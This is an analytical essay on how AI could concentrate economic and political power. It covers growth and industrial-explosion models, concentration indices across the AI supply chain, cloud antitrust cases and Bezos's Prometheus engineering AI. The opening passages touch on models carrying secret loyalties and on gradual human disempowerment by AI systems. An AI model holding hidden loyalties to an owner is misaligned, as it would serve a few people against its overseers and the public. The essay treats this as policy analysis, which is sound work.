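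A rule against inserting secret loyalties can still obstruct an owner who depends on the current model to build the next one. If the model refuses, the owner has to ask engineers to do it, and they may object or reveal the plan. Forethought recommends training research models to refuse such requests, letting outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties, and designing security that even senior executives can't bypass. Government oversight adds a check that no executive can remove alone.

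Rules about illegitimate power do little to limit power gained by economic means. A model that would never help with a coup can still help its owner buy factories, outbid competitors for scarce parts or prepare a lobbying campaign, all of which can be legal.

### States that no longer depend on their citizens

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call one version of the economic argument the *intelligence curse*. As 80,000 Hours presents it, governments serve their citizens partly out of self-interest, because healthy, contented people work better, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If AI did most of the work and AI companies provided most of the revenue, this motive would disappear. Governments might then cater mainly to the companies. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) compares such a government to rulers who live on oil revenue and can ignore their people.

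The comparison is weaker than it seems, because Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, which suggests that institutions matter as well as the source of revenue. Pensioners pay little tax on wages and don't serve in the army, yet politicians court them because they vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Hadshar responds that elections may come too rarely to keep up with very fast change, and that lobbying and misinformation could distort them. So the intelligence curse threatens an established democracy only when combined with some epistemic interference. It is a more immediate danger where elections are already weak.

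A government could also come to depend on a few companies for revenue well before AI replaces most workers. If two AI companies paid a third of a country's taxes, ministers would hesitate to offend them. Ministers would have to concede more if the companies could leave. A developer can book its profits abroad fairly easily, but it can't move a power plant or a factory.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose power without anyone seizing it. As MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) summarise the argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, competition pushes companies and governments to hand tasks to AI systems that perform them better than people do. Each transfer may be voluntary and sensible, but together they make human participation unnecessary and erode human influence. At the extreme, no human is in charge. If the process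 stopped short of that, the few people who still directed the AI systems could hold the power that everyone else had lost.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that delegation alone doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment. People may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing a system, and institutions that can reverse the arrangement. An argument that disempowerment would be permanent has to explain why each of these safeguards would fail. In industry, some of them can be tested directly. For example, a water company can find out whether its staff can still run a treatment plant by hand, and how long it would take to install another supplier's software.

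### Factories that build factories

The arguments so far concern work and taxes, but control over physical production also matters because production supplies weapons, energy and the machines that make other machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could cause an *industrial explosion*, a rapid and sustained acceleration in the growth of physical output. Today a manufacturer that doubles its machines also needs more people to run them. This limit would disappear if AI ran the machines and robots built more robots. In their toy example, automated factories can copy themselves in two years. If the owners devote three-quarters of the factories to copying, their number grows by 75 percent every two years and doubles about every two and a half years.

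Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, instead uses US government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017. These purchases approximate how much steel, electricity and machining each product requires. Binder calculates that if AI and robots could do all the work, output could double about once a year, or every 20 months if half of it went to consumption. Reaching that pace would take longer, because few automated factories exist yet and electricity generation alone would need about four years to double.

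The tables make this a better estimate than extending a growth curve, but they can't show whether AI will ever do all the work. Grilo (2026) makes a similar objection in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, arguing that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is.

Binder argues that even if one task in 20 resisted automation, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour, because the workers freed from the other 19 could do the remaining one. This assumes that they can learn it. If the remaining task is certifying turbine blades, most would need years to learn it.

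Production of humanoid robots is growing much faster than production of robotic arms, but from a much smaller base. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and were doubling output every six months. They made 570,000 robotic arms, but that output was doubling only every eight years. Wars and comparable shocks have raised the growth rate of production by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the cases Epoch AI considers most similar. All these figures are for factories run by people, so they indicate how fast a build-up might start rather than how fast it could eventually become.

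New technology could loosen the physical limits, if research itself doesn't run into them. MacAskill and Moorhouse model the growth rate of technology as

g = 0.75 × (0.7c + 0.3p) / 2.4,

where c is the growth rate of research thinking and p that of the equipment and physical labour used in research. With both growing at 4 percent a year, about the historical rate for research effort, technology improves by 1.25 percent. To make it improve ten times as fast with no growth in equipment, thinking would have to grow by 57 percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI's contribution to grow much faster than that once it matches human researchers. But their formula allows extra thinking to make up for missing experiments without limit. Simulation can replace many tests of a jet engine, yet if the engine has to run for months on a test stand before an airline may use it, more thinking won't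 shorten those months.

A full industrial explosion would not by itself put a few people in control, because the economy in Binder's estimate could contain thousands of competing owners. But MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if wages shrink as a share of income, most of the gains go to the owners of capital and land, who are fewer than wage earners, and people without property can no longer catch up by working hard. *How to Count AIs* calls who would gain most a hard economic question that depends on how several markets respond. If AI became cheap and factories stayed scarce, for instance, manufacturers might gain more than AI developers.

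### Could one group outgrow everyone else?

Suppose that a group produces a share s of the world's output and grows by g a year, while everyone else grows by r. Each year the ratio of the group's output to everyone else's rises by a factor of (1 + g)/(1 + r). The group reaches half of world output after

t = ln[(1 − s)/s] / ln[(1 + g)/(1 + r)] years.

If a group produces 1 percent of total output and grows by 50 percent a year while the rest grows by 3 percent, it will take ln 99 / ln(1.5/1.03) = 12.2 years to reach half of total output. If the group grows by 10 percent a year instead, it will take 69.9 years.

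| Situation | Group's growth | Others' growth | Years from 1% to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, lasting advantage | 50% | 3% | 12 |
| A tax takes two-fifths of the profit the group would reinvest | 30% | 3% | 20 |
| Others copy part of the technology | 50% | 20% | 21 |
| Others copy most of it | 50% | 40% | 67 |
| Modest advantage | 10% | 3% | 70 |

The result depends on how large the gap between the growth rates is and how long it lasts. If competitors caught up after three years and everyone then grew at the same pace, the group's share would remain at about 3 percent. To keep the gap open for 12 years, the group would have to multiply its output about 140-fold. World output is about $110 trillion a year, so the group's annual output would rise from $1.1 trillion to roughly $156 trillion, more than the whole world produces now.

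A company is also further from 1 percent of world output than its sales suggest. Walmart's revenue of $680 billion equals about 0.6 percent of that output, but most of the money pays for goods that other companies made, which economists count as those companies' output.

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson examines how such a growth gap could arise. A head start widens in relative terms when growth is *superexponential*, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, but not when growth is exponential. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with two economies on the curve e^(t²), one of them a period ahead. The leader's output is e^(2t+1) times the follower's, or about 20 times at t = 1 and 150 times at t = 2.

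This mechanism works against a small group. The countries left behind can trade with one another and so grow as one large economy. If the United States had 25 percent of world output and stopped trading, the rest of the world would outgrow it, assuming everyone had the same AI. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output at the start and must be willing to lose some trade. A group that starts with 1 percent could outgrow the others only if it had technology that they lacked.

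Others tend to get such technology quickly, which is the objection Davidson finds most convincing. Rivals can train their models on the outputs of a model sold to the public, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. Most of the world's factories are also outside the country that leads in AI. An American model might direct workers in a German plant to build better robots, but the plant and the robots would be in Germany. The German owner might keep most of the profit if several AI companies competed for the contract, but a lone supplier could take most of it. A reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied on the forum LessWrong that a developer with no human staff would have nobody to leak its secrets. That would protect the AI's design better than the designs of the products it helps to make.

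Davidson calculates what a single company would need to outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more than half of the world's physical capital, which is worth about $400 trillion. If it began with $1 trillion of machines that could copy themselves every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. But Davidson earlier estimated that machines built soon after AI reaches human level would take about a year to double. At that pace, $1 trillion would take nearly nine years to reach $400 trillion, even if nobody else built anything, whereas leads in AI have lasted about a year. Davidson thinks success is unlikely but possible, and adds in a later note that it is more plausible if AI first improves itself enough to speed up manufacturing technology.

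That improvement may not come. A long monopoly depends on AI accelerating AI research so strongly that the leader pulls away, and 80,000 Hours accepts that this feedback could be weak. Binder reports that researchers at frontier developers have largely stopped writing their own code, so AI already does part of the work. But competitors use AI this way too, and if the feedback speeds up every developer, their relative positions stay much the same.

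Throughout the period, the company would also have to keep its government from intervening by lobbying, going to court and making officials depend on its services. The scenario therefore assumes much of the political power that the company's wealth is supposed to explain.

### Claiming scarce resources early

A temporary lead can have lasting effects if the leader uses it to secure things that others can't later reproduce. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention rare minerals, good sites for power generation, large numbers of patents, and regulations written to suit the first company to arrive. A developer that used its models to identify which mineral deposits or grid connections would soon become valuable could buy them before the sellers understood their worth. Controlling a few such inputs would be enough to create chokepoints, even if the developer never outgrew anyone else.

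Space is the extreme case, because the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy. Davidson considers it plausible, though not certain, that a country with 60 percent of world output could take more than 90 percent of the solar system's resources. Other countries might see the danger and claim their own share. Even a proportionate division would make a temporary lead permanent if the leader claimed its share at the peak of its advantage.

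On Earth, the leader would hold these assets under licences and property rights that states enforce. A government can tax a mine, refuse to renew a permit or limit a patent. It is likely to do so only if it notices in time and the owner has not already helped write the rules.

### Law, taxation and the case for fewer developers

Binder argues that a ban on automated industry would fail because production would move to a more permissive state or country, which would then grow rich. This is a good reason to doubt that one country could stop the technology, but a weaker reason to think that the owners would escape control. Companies could make governments compete on tax rates, as they do now, but their factories would still be on the territory of a government with courts, police and a tax office.

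Existing law addresses part of the problem. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) lists the European Union's competition law, Digital Markets Act, AI Act and data-protection rules as parts of a response. It describes concentrated power as most harmful when people can't understand a decision, negotiate its conditions, change provider or obtain a review. By that standard, a second AI supplier does little to help a factory that can't afford to switch.

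80,000 Hours expects people who hold power today, including voters and the media, to resist losing it if they can see what is happening. Public information about what AI systems can do and who has access to them is therefore valuable on almost any view of the risk. However, officials who can inspect and direct AI companies could use the companies' systems to entrench themselves, so stronger oversight that guards against a corporate power grab may make a government one easier.

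Some people would accept more concentration of power in return for safety. A sole developer would have no competitor to race and less reason to skimp on testing, and fewer people would have access to AI that could help build biological weapons. Hadshar takes this argument seriously but answers that the contest to become the sole developer could be reckless, and that regulation and international agreements can reduce the same dangers without giving one company control. It is uncertain whether these measures would work in time, and 80,000 Hours does not claim to know whether concentration would raise or lower the other risks overall.

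### What 272 experts expected

Much of this literature comes from people connected with Forethought, so agreement within it is weak evidence. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) consulted a wider group of 272 experts from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

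The experts considered 24 risks over five years. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would carry on as before, and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations", meaning sensible and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

Power centralisation ranked fourth in average severity, at 3.47 out of 5, but its exact rank means little because the three risks above it each scored 3.49. On average, the experts estimated an 18.0 percent chance (95 percent confidence interval 12.1 to 24.8) that it would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if nothing changed, and an 11 percent chance with mitigations. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5 percent included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 percent.

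The 18 percent covers more than the chance that someone seizes a government. Saeri and colleagues defined the risk to include the unfair distribution of AI's benefits and greater inequality. They counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than $100 billion in financial losses, more than a million deaths or a global collapse of democracy. An expert who expected large economic losses could therefore have given the same answer as one who expected a dictatorship.

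The percentages are also probably too high. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than proven forecasters do. Nobody has a historical frequency to check the answers against. The study can still establish that concern about concentrated power extends well beyond one research group, and it can show how that concern compares with other worries rated on the same scale.

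The experts rated competition between developers and power centralisation as about equally severe risks, at 3.49 and 3.47. These ratings give little support for accepting much more of one risk to reduce the other, for example by having fewer developers. But the experts expected mitigations to cut the chance of catastrophe from competition by about 10 percentage points, to 7 percent, and from power centralisation by only 7 points. Each expert had to imagine what the mitigations would be, so the difference only weakly suggests that concentrated power would be harder to correct.

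The panel rated AI users as extremely vulnerable to power centralisation. It rated manufacturing among the sectors less vulnerable to AI risks in general. Saeri and colleagues describe these sectors as having adopted less AI.

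## How concentrated the supply of AI is

Market shares roughly indicate whether only a few firms can supply industrial AI. Competition authorities usually combine them into a single number, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index.

### The index, worked on rocket launches

If the firms in a market have shares s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, written as fractions, the index is

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …).

Squaring the market shares gives large firms more weight. A market with five equal-sized firms scores 2,000, and one with six scores 1,667. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

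US authorities call a market highly concentrated when it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is between the scores of markets with five and six equal firms. Under the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, they presume that a merger harms competition if it leaves the market above that threshold and adds more than 100 points, though the companies can try to rebut the presumption. A merger between firms with shares of 20 and 5 percent adds 2 × 20 × 5 = 200 points. Competition does not change abruptly at 1,800. The authorities set the threshold there in 1982, raised it to 2,500 in 2010 and returned it to 1,800 in 2023.

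Rocket launches are a convenient example because the customer has published each supplier's share. In April 2025 the US Space Force announced how it expected to divide 54 of its most demanding launches (*Space Systems Command awards National Security Space Launch Phase 3 Lane 2*, 2025). SpaceX would get 28, United Launch Alliance (ULA, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin) would get 19, and Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin would get 7.

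| Supplier | Missions | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 28 | 51.9% | 2,689 |
| ULA | 19 | 35.2% | 1,238 |
| Blue Origin | 7 | 13.0% | 168 |
| Total | 54 | 100% | 4,095 |

A score of 4,095 is equivalent to a market split among 2.4 equal firms. The index is lower, at about 3,720, when weighted by the expected value of the contracts ($5.9 billion, $5.4 billion and $2.4 billion). It rises to 6,543 for the first nine missions, of which Space Systems Command (2025) assigned seven to SpaceX and two to ULA. Blue Origin could not receive any missions until the following year.

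These shares are also unusual because a single customer, the Space Force, chose them. It wants several suppliers so that it can always reach orbit, and the index partly reflects that policy. Price may explain some of SpaceX's lead. In the first round, SpaceX's missions cost an average of $121 million and ULA's $214 million, though the missions were not identical. A large share won through lower prices is a different problem from one that a supplier keeps because its customers can't switch.

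### From AI models to minerals

Akimitsu applied the same index to the whole supply chain behind AI, from the models customers use down to the metals in the chips. The data come from official statistics, trade bodies and market-research firms, and the code and sources are public. Each figure has one of four labels. *Measured* figures are official statistics or direct counts, and *derived* figures are calculated from them. *Modelled* figures are estimates with stated assumptions. *Proxy* figures substitute for quantities nobody has measured, such as shares of cloud revenue used in place of shares of computing capacity.

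Where a source groups small suppliers together, Akimitsu includes them in the size of the market but leaves their squared shares out of the index. If the shares are right, the true index is therefore at least as high as the reported one.

| Layer | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| AI models, by use | 19% (one firm) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 |
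| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Graphite processing | 93% (China) | 8,649 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

The supply of AI is least concentrated at the point where customers buy and much more concentrated further up the supply chain. A manufacturer may compare a dozen AI models, but they mostly run on chips packaged by one Taiwanese company and printed with one Dutch company's machines. Public debate about competition in AI has mostly concerned the models, which Akimitsu argues is the wrong focus.

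Several of these scores are less informative than they appear. The 8,100 for packaging is 90 squared, so it is only as reliable as one market-research estimate of TSMC's share. The conclusion doesn't require that estimate to be exact, because the index would still be at least 6,400 if TSMC's share were 80 percent. For AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models, Akimitsu reports only that one firm supplies about 86 percent, which implies an index of at least 7,396.

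The rows are also less comparable than their common scale suggests, because the mineral scores treat all the producers in a country as one supplier. Gallium's score of 9,804 therefore describes the leverage of a state, while the lithography score describes the position of a company. If five equal Chinese companies made 99 percent of the world's gallium, they would score about 1,960 counted separately and about 9,800 counted as one country. The lower score is the better guide to price if the companies compete, but the higher one applies if Beijing refuses export licences, since none of them could then sell abroad.

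### Many developers, two countries

The same distinction matters for AI models, which Akimitsu finds are much more concentrated by country than by developer. Usage figures from the routing service OpenRouter on 20 July 2026 give an index of 1,149, about the same as nine equal firms. A count of the frontier models that each developer released in 2025 gives about 490, the equivalent of 20 equal developers. When the models are grouped by the developer's country, the index is far higher, and it rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in the first seven months of 2026.

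That last figure is based on only 23 models. It matches a split of 16, 6 and 1 between three countries, and moving one model from the first country to the second would lower it to 5,198. The figures for 2025 are more reliable because they cover 164 frontier models, of which Chinese organisations released 79 and American ones 68. Those two shares alone give 4,040, and the other 17 models could add little more than 100 points. Concentration by country was therefore already more than twice the US threshold in 2025, the last full year, even if the jump in 2026 turns out to be an effect of the small sample.

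A factory in Brazil or Poland may have a dozen possible suppliers, but only two governments could cut most of them off. Akimitsu concludes that competition among developers is a matter for antitrust law, while concentration by country is a matter for foreign policy and export controls.

The country index overstates the danger in one respect, because many Chinese models are open-weight and China can't recall the copies that factories have already downloaded.

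### How China came to control gallium, and for how long

The price of gallium outside China rose sharply after China restricted exports in 2023 and 2024. Gallium has no ore of its own, so geology doesn't explain China's control of it. Refiners recover it from material processed in alumina plants, which supply the aluminium industry. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan each stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared. The index rose from 9,401 in 2020 to 9,804 in 2025. Western plants refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. According to an assessment that Akimitsu cites, existing alumina and zinc plants could produce five times the present world output of gallium if their owners installed the equipment to recover it.

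Since the controls began, companies have announced recovery projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan, South Korea and the United States. Each use of the threat gives buyers a reason to pay for a substitute. They will still depend on China while the equipment is being built, and a Chinese price cut could bankrupt the new producers, as earlier cuts did the old ones.

Graphite follows a similar pattern. China holds 32 percent of known reserves but processes 93 percent of the world's supply, and the index rises from 1,833 for reserves to 6,114 for mining and 8,649 for processing. Other countries could build processing plants. It is uncertain whether a newcomer could make competing lithography machines, because it would have to reproduce ASML's technology. Both markets score near the index's maximum, but the scores don't show whether a few years of investment could remove a lead or whether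 it might last for decades.

### When the index misleads

Low scores at the customer's end of the chain are weak evidence of low concentration in industrial use, because the usage index relies on OpenRouter's figures. A manufacturer that signs a contract directly with a developer, or uses the agent built into its Siemens software, may not appear in those figures. Akimitsu calls the index a proxy and warns that it shifts from month to month.

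Another flaw in counting models is that a mediocre model adds as much to its developer's share as the best one. If 20 developers release models but only two of those models can reliably plan tests for a jet engine, the index for an engine maker choosing between them is at least 5,000. A developer could also raise its share by releasing several small variants of the same model.

A modest concentration index can coexist with market power, as it does in cloud computing. UA.News' *EU prepares to designate Amazon and Microsoft cloud services as gatekeepers* gives worldwide shares of 28 percent for Amazon, 21 percent for Microsoft and 14 percent for Google, which produce an index of 1,421, close to Akimitsu's 1,410. But in the United Kingdom, Data Centre Review's *AWS, Microsoft to face competition probe as CMA concludes UK cloud market* (2025) puts Amazon and Microsoft at between 30 and 40 percent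 of spending each. Those two shares alone produce an index between 1,800 and 3,200. Whether the market counts as highly concentrated depends on whether British customers can treat suppliers worldwide as alternatives.

A supplier's power also depends on how hard it is for customers to switch, which market shares don't measure. After a two-year investigation, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software through the UK digital markets competition* (2026) attributes this partly to the fees customers pay to move their data out and the technical work of running software on more than one cloud.

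A high concentration score does not by itself show market power, since efficient firms can also win large shares, as Demsetz argued. The economist Carl Shapiro, whom Akimitsu cites, holds that one has to ask why concentration rose in each market. How the market is defined can also reverse the apparent trend. One study Akimitsu reviews found that US concentration rose nationally from 1990 to 2014 but fell within local areas. Another found that the typical concentration index in narrowly defined US product markets fell between 1994 and 2019.

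Akimitsu replies that each layer of the AI supply chain avoids this difficulty because it is a single step with few or no substitutes. This is persuasive for lithography and packaging, but much less so for models, since a buyer may be able to use a smaller model, an older one or ordinary engineering software.

Even regulators with access to confidential evidence disagree about where a market ends. Mondaq's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) describes their reviews of a merger between Getty Images and Shutterstock, the two largest suppliers of stock photographs. The US Department of Justice approved it without conditions, partly because AI image generators now compete with both companies. The UK's CMA required the sale of Shutterstock's editorial business. Both decisions may be sensible, because a generated image can't replace a news photograph of a real event, such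 as an election.

### Ties between cloud companies and AI developers

The index also treats the firms it counts as independent. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (Marciniak, 2026) points out that several competing models may depend on the same cloud company or chip supplier. Suppose ten developers each have a tenth of the market, for an index of 1,000. If six rent their computing from one cloud company and four from another, the index for the computing they rely on is 60² + 40² = 5,200. A customer who buys from two developers as a precaution may still lose both in one cloud outage.

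Cloud companies have invested heavily in the AI developers that rent their computing power. According to public reports, by early 2025 Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered the five companies to supply information about these deals, including terms they had not published.

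The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) found that cloud providers required the AI developers they invested in to spend a large part of the money on the provider's own cloud services. The providers received equity and some rights to revenue, and in some cases exclusive rights or a say in decisions. They could also see technical and financial information that other companies could not, which might help them build competing models. In return, the developers got discounted computing.

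The FTC's staff warned that these terms could make it harder for a developer to change clouds and could leave other developers short of computing power. They presented these as risks to watch and did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. Their evidence covers three partnerships and mostly ends in September 2024. Such partnerships have become less exclusive since then, so the report is weak evidence of how much influence cloud companies have over developers now, though it remains good evidence of how a cloud company can gain that influence without buying the developer.

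The CMA's investigation found that AI had so far had a limited effect on competition between clouds but expected the effect to grow, given the close ties between cloud companies and developers, according to City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags ‘harmful’ cloud dominance*. The investigation also found that Microsoft charged Amazon and Google much more for some of its business software than it charged customers of its own cloud. This resembles foreclosure, because it made the software more expensive to run on the competing clouds.

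In March 2026 Amazon and Microsoft promised to let departing UK customers move their data free of charge for at least 180 days and to lower the fees for using several clouds at once. The CMA welcomed this but saw no material progress on Microsoft's software prices. It decided to investigate Microsoft's business software, where the company was adding AI assistants and agents. It also noted that AI coding agents should reduce the engineering work of switching clouds. This could weaken one source of the cloud companies' power, even as AI increases demand for their services.

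The European Union went further in June 2026, when the European Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act. In *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), the Commission acknowledges that neither service meets the law's numerical thresholds, and relies instead on their importance as a route between businesses and customers. Designation would require the two services to work with competing ones and would limit practices that lock customers in, according to The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny*. The newspaper's sources expected the final decision in November 2026 but said it could be delayed.

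US authorities let large AI deals proceed in the first half of 2026. Nvidia drew attention with a $20 billion deal to license the start-up Groq's technology and hire its leaders. Many deals of this kind don't require advance notice to the authorities because the buyer acquires neither shares nor assets. According to Mondaq, the FTC's chairman said in January that the agency was examining whether companies had designed some of them to avoid review.

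Akimitsu claims that antitrust law can't reach the most concentrated layers of the AI supply chain because they are in foreign or state hands. This is true of gallium and, from Washington's point of view, of lithography. But Nvidia, which leads the market for AI accelerators, is an American company, so the obstacle there is how US authorities write and use their own rules.

### What a measure for industrial AI would need

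No public series appears to measure concentration in industrial AI. Akimitsu's layers cover the inputs that all AI uses, with no separate figure for the products that factories, utilities or aircraft makers buy. Adding up sales of everything called industrial AI would not show how concentrated the market is for each customer. Suppose 20 suppliers of equal size serve ten different tasks, with two suppliers for each task. The concentration index for all 20 suppliers combined is 500, but the index for each task is 5,000.

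A useful data series on concentration would define each market by the task the software performs. Competition authorities often ask whether a single owner of all the products in a proposed market could profitably raise prices by about 5 percent. If too many customers would switch to an alternative, the market is too narrow and should include that alternative. Software that inspects turbine blades is probably its own market by this test, since software that plans power grids can't replace it. Older methods may also belong in a market if customers still have people who can use them. Where a regulator or insurer accepts only certain products, the market should exclude the others.

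Concentration needs to be measured separately for new and existing customers, because an existing customer may be unable to switch suppliers. A company that builds AI for its own use, as GE Aerospace does for some inspections, depends less on outside suppliers, but it gives other manufacturers more choice only if it also sells to them.

Revenue is a poor basis for the shares, because losing a cheap product can stop an expensive production line. The share of output that would halt without each supplier, and the time customers would need to replace that supplier, would be more informative. The series would also have to record which model and which cloud each product runs on, so that ten brands built on one model are not counted as ten independent suppliers. Most of this information is in private contracts. An authority with the FTC's power to demand documents could collect it and publish the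 totals without naming customers.

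## What AI does in engineering and factories, and who is buying them

A company that owned the best engineering AI might dominate the industries that use it, but only if the AI shortened the whole path from an idea to a product on sale and competitors couldn't get something similar in the meantime. Investors have valued Prometheus, the start-up that Jeff Bezos runs with the former Google X executive Vik Bajaj, at $41 billion before it has released a product. Newspapers also report a plan to buy manufacturers, which would give Bezos factories as well as AI.

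### Prometheus, its money and its data

The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the start-up had $6.2 billion in funding, some of it from Bezos. Fortune (2025), summarising that report, said the company would develop AI for engineering and manufacturing in computers, aerospace and cars. The founders said little in public until June 2026, when they told CNBC (2026) that they were raising $12 billion.

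The two rounds add up to $18.2 billion, but Bezos put the total at about $14.5 billion in November 2026. The rounds probably overlap, by about $3.7 billion if Bezos's total is right. *估值410亿美元，贝佐斯打造“物理世界的OpenAI”* (宇航猿, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark, says the second round's $12 billion includes some money from earlier arrangements. The company-research site Sacra gives a total of at least $16.2 billion, apparently by adding the first round's $6.2 billion to the $10 billion that newspapers expected from the second before it closed.

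Bajaj described the planned "artificial general engineer" to CNBC as a set of tools that would simulate a product's physics and manufacturing processes, so that human engineers could improve the design before building a prototype. Bezos suggested that a jet engine that now takes a thousand people more than ten years might take five years, two or even one. Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* (2026) reports that the company isn't automating factories or making robots, though its customers could use the tools to design factories and robots.

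Chatbots learned largely from text on the internet, which contains few of the measurements that engineers need. Prometheus creates most of its own data, and according to 宇航猿 much of it comes from simulation. A conventional simulator divides a part into many small cells and solves the equations of physics across them, and engineers can spend days or weeks setting up a single run. Developers can run the simulator on thousands of shapes and train a neural network, called a *surrogate model*, to predict the result directly from the shape. The surrogate makes a prediction in seconds, but it inherits the simulator's errors. It is also least reliable for designs unlike those it was trained on, and these are often the designs that matter most to an inventor.

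Simulation also can't supply facts that nobody has recorded. Bezos's example was precision casting, in which workers look for cracks in X-ray images of a part, add insulation at certain points of the mould and try again. Many plants have no digital equipment to capture this knowledge. Prometheus gets some test results from manufacturers, but Bezos has advised companies with unique data not to share it. Prometheus may intend to produce more measurements of its own. In August 2026 it leased about 9,300 square metres of a former steelworks in Oakland, California, partly for the site's heavy-duty power supply.

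### Designs in 12 hours

At a summit held by the news outlet Semafor in November 2026, Bezos said that the company's tools could finish in 12 hours some design tasks that had taken teams of 10 to 20 people six to nine months. His examples were analogue chips, radios and valves. Mint's *Bezos Weighs In on Nvidia CEO Drama* and HotNews.ro's *Jeff Bezos explică de ce AI-ul actual nu poate construi obiecte fizice* both report the same appearance, so they confirm what he said but add no evidence that the tools work.

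By that account, 12 hours of computing replaces 5 to 15 years of one engineer's work. How impressive this is depends on details missing from the reports. They don't specify whether a valve design counted as finished when it passed a simulation or only after a metal valve had survived repeated use at high pressure. They also omit how many attempts failed, how much human correction the successful ones needed, and whether the team had solved similar problems before. In a good public test, Prometheus and an experienced team would work from the same new specification, and an outside laboratory would measure both designs once they were built.

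宇航猿 describes a demonstration in which an engineer who had worked on NASA's Mars helicopter used a single prompt to ask the system to redesign it. The system compared several layouts, asked about unclear requirements and chose two rotors turning in opposite directions on one shaft, much like the real aircraft. It also calculated blade dimensions for the thin Martian air. This is some evidence that the system can weigh alternatives, but NASA's design is public and famous, so it may have been in the system's training data.

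Blue Origin, Bezos's rocket company, has privately tried Prometheus's tools on two projects, with no published results. It isn't a typical customer, and its chief executive, David Limp, has joined the Prometheus board, though Axios reports that Prometheus has no corporate ties to Blue Origin or Amazon. A paying customer that had no connection to Bezos and could choose other software would be stronger evidence.

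Nicholas Nadeau, an engineer at Onix quoted in Observer's *Jeff Bezos Missed the LLM Boom* (2026), questioned whether Prometheus is building a model that has itself learned the physics or an AI agent that works through a design using existing simulators. He complained that the phrase "artificial general engineer" lets Bezos avoid choosing. According to 宇航猿, Prometheus is working on both. An anonymous early researcher at Prometheus doubted that one system could cover such different fields, saying that there is no such thing as a single general engineer.

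### From a finished design to a product on sale

A faster design stage shortens a project only as far as design was holding it up. If AI makes a share d of the schedule k times as fast, the project takes

(1 − d) + d/k

of its former time. Reducing six months to 12 hours is a 365-fold improvement. For an engine programme that now takes ten years, the result depends mostly on d:

| Share of the schedule that AI speeds up | Total time if that share runs 10 times as fast | Total time if it runs 365 times as fast |
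|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.3 years | 7.0 years |
| 50% | 5.5 years | 5.0 years |
| 70% | 3.7 years | 3.0 years |
| 90% | 1.9 years | 1.0 year |

To deliver an engine in one year, the tools would therefore have to speed up about nine-tenths of the schedule, including most of the testing and much of the preparation for production. Bajaj acknowledged to CNBC that proving a design usually takes years of building prototypes.

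The law requires some of that proof. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires a new jet engine to complete a 150-hour endurance test. The manufacturer must also show that the casing will contain a fan blade that breaks off at full speed, and that the engine can withstand sucking in birds. GE's GE9X, built for a large Boeing airliner, first ran on a test stand in 2016 and received its FAA certificate in September 2020, after nine test engines had run for a total of nearly 5,000 hours.

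The 5,000 hours, divided among nine engines, come to less than a month of continuous running for each. Most of the four years went to other work, such as building the engines, taking them apart for inspection and correcting faults. Better simulation could save much of this time if it helped engineers get more designs right the first time. FAA rules already allow manufacturers to replace certain engine tests with analysis if they can show that it is equivalent. But they can show this only by comparing a new tool's predictions with many physical results, so the tool will probably save the least time on the first products designed with it.

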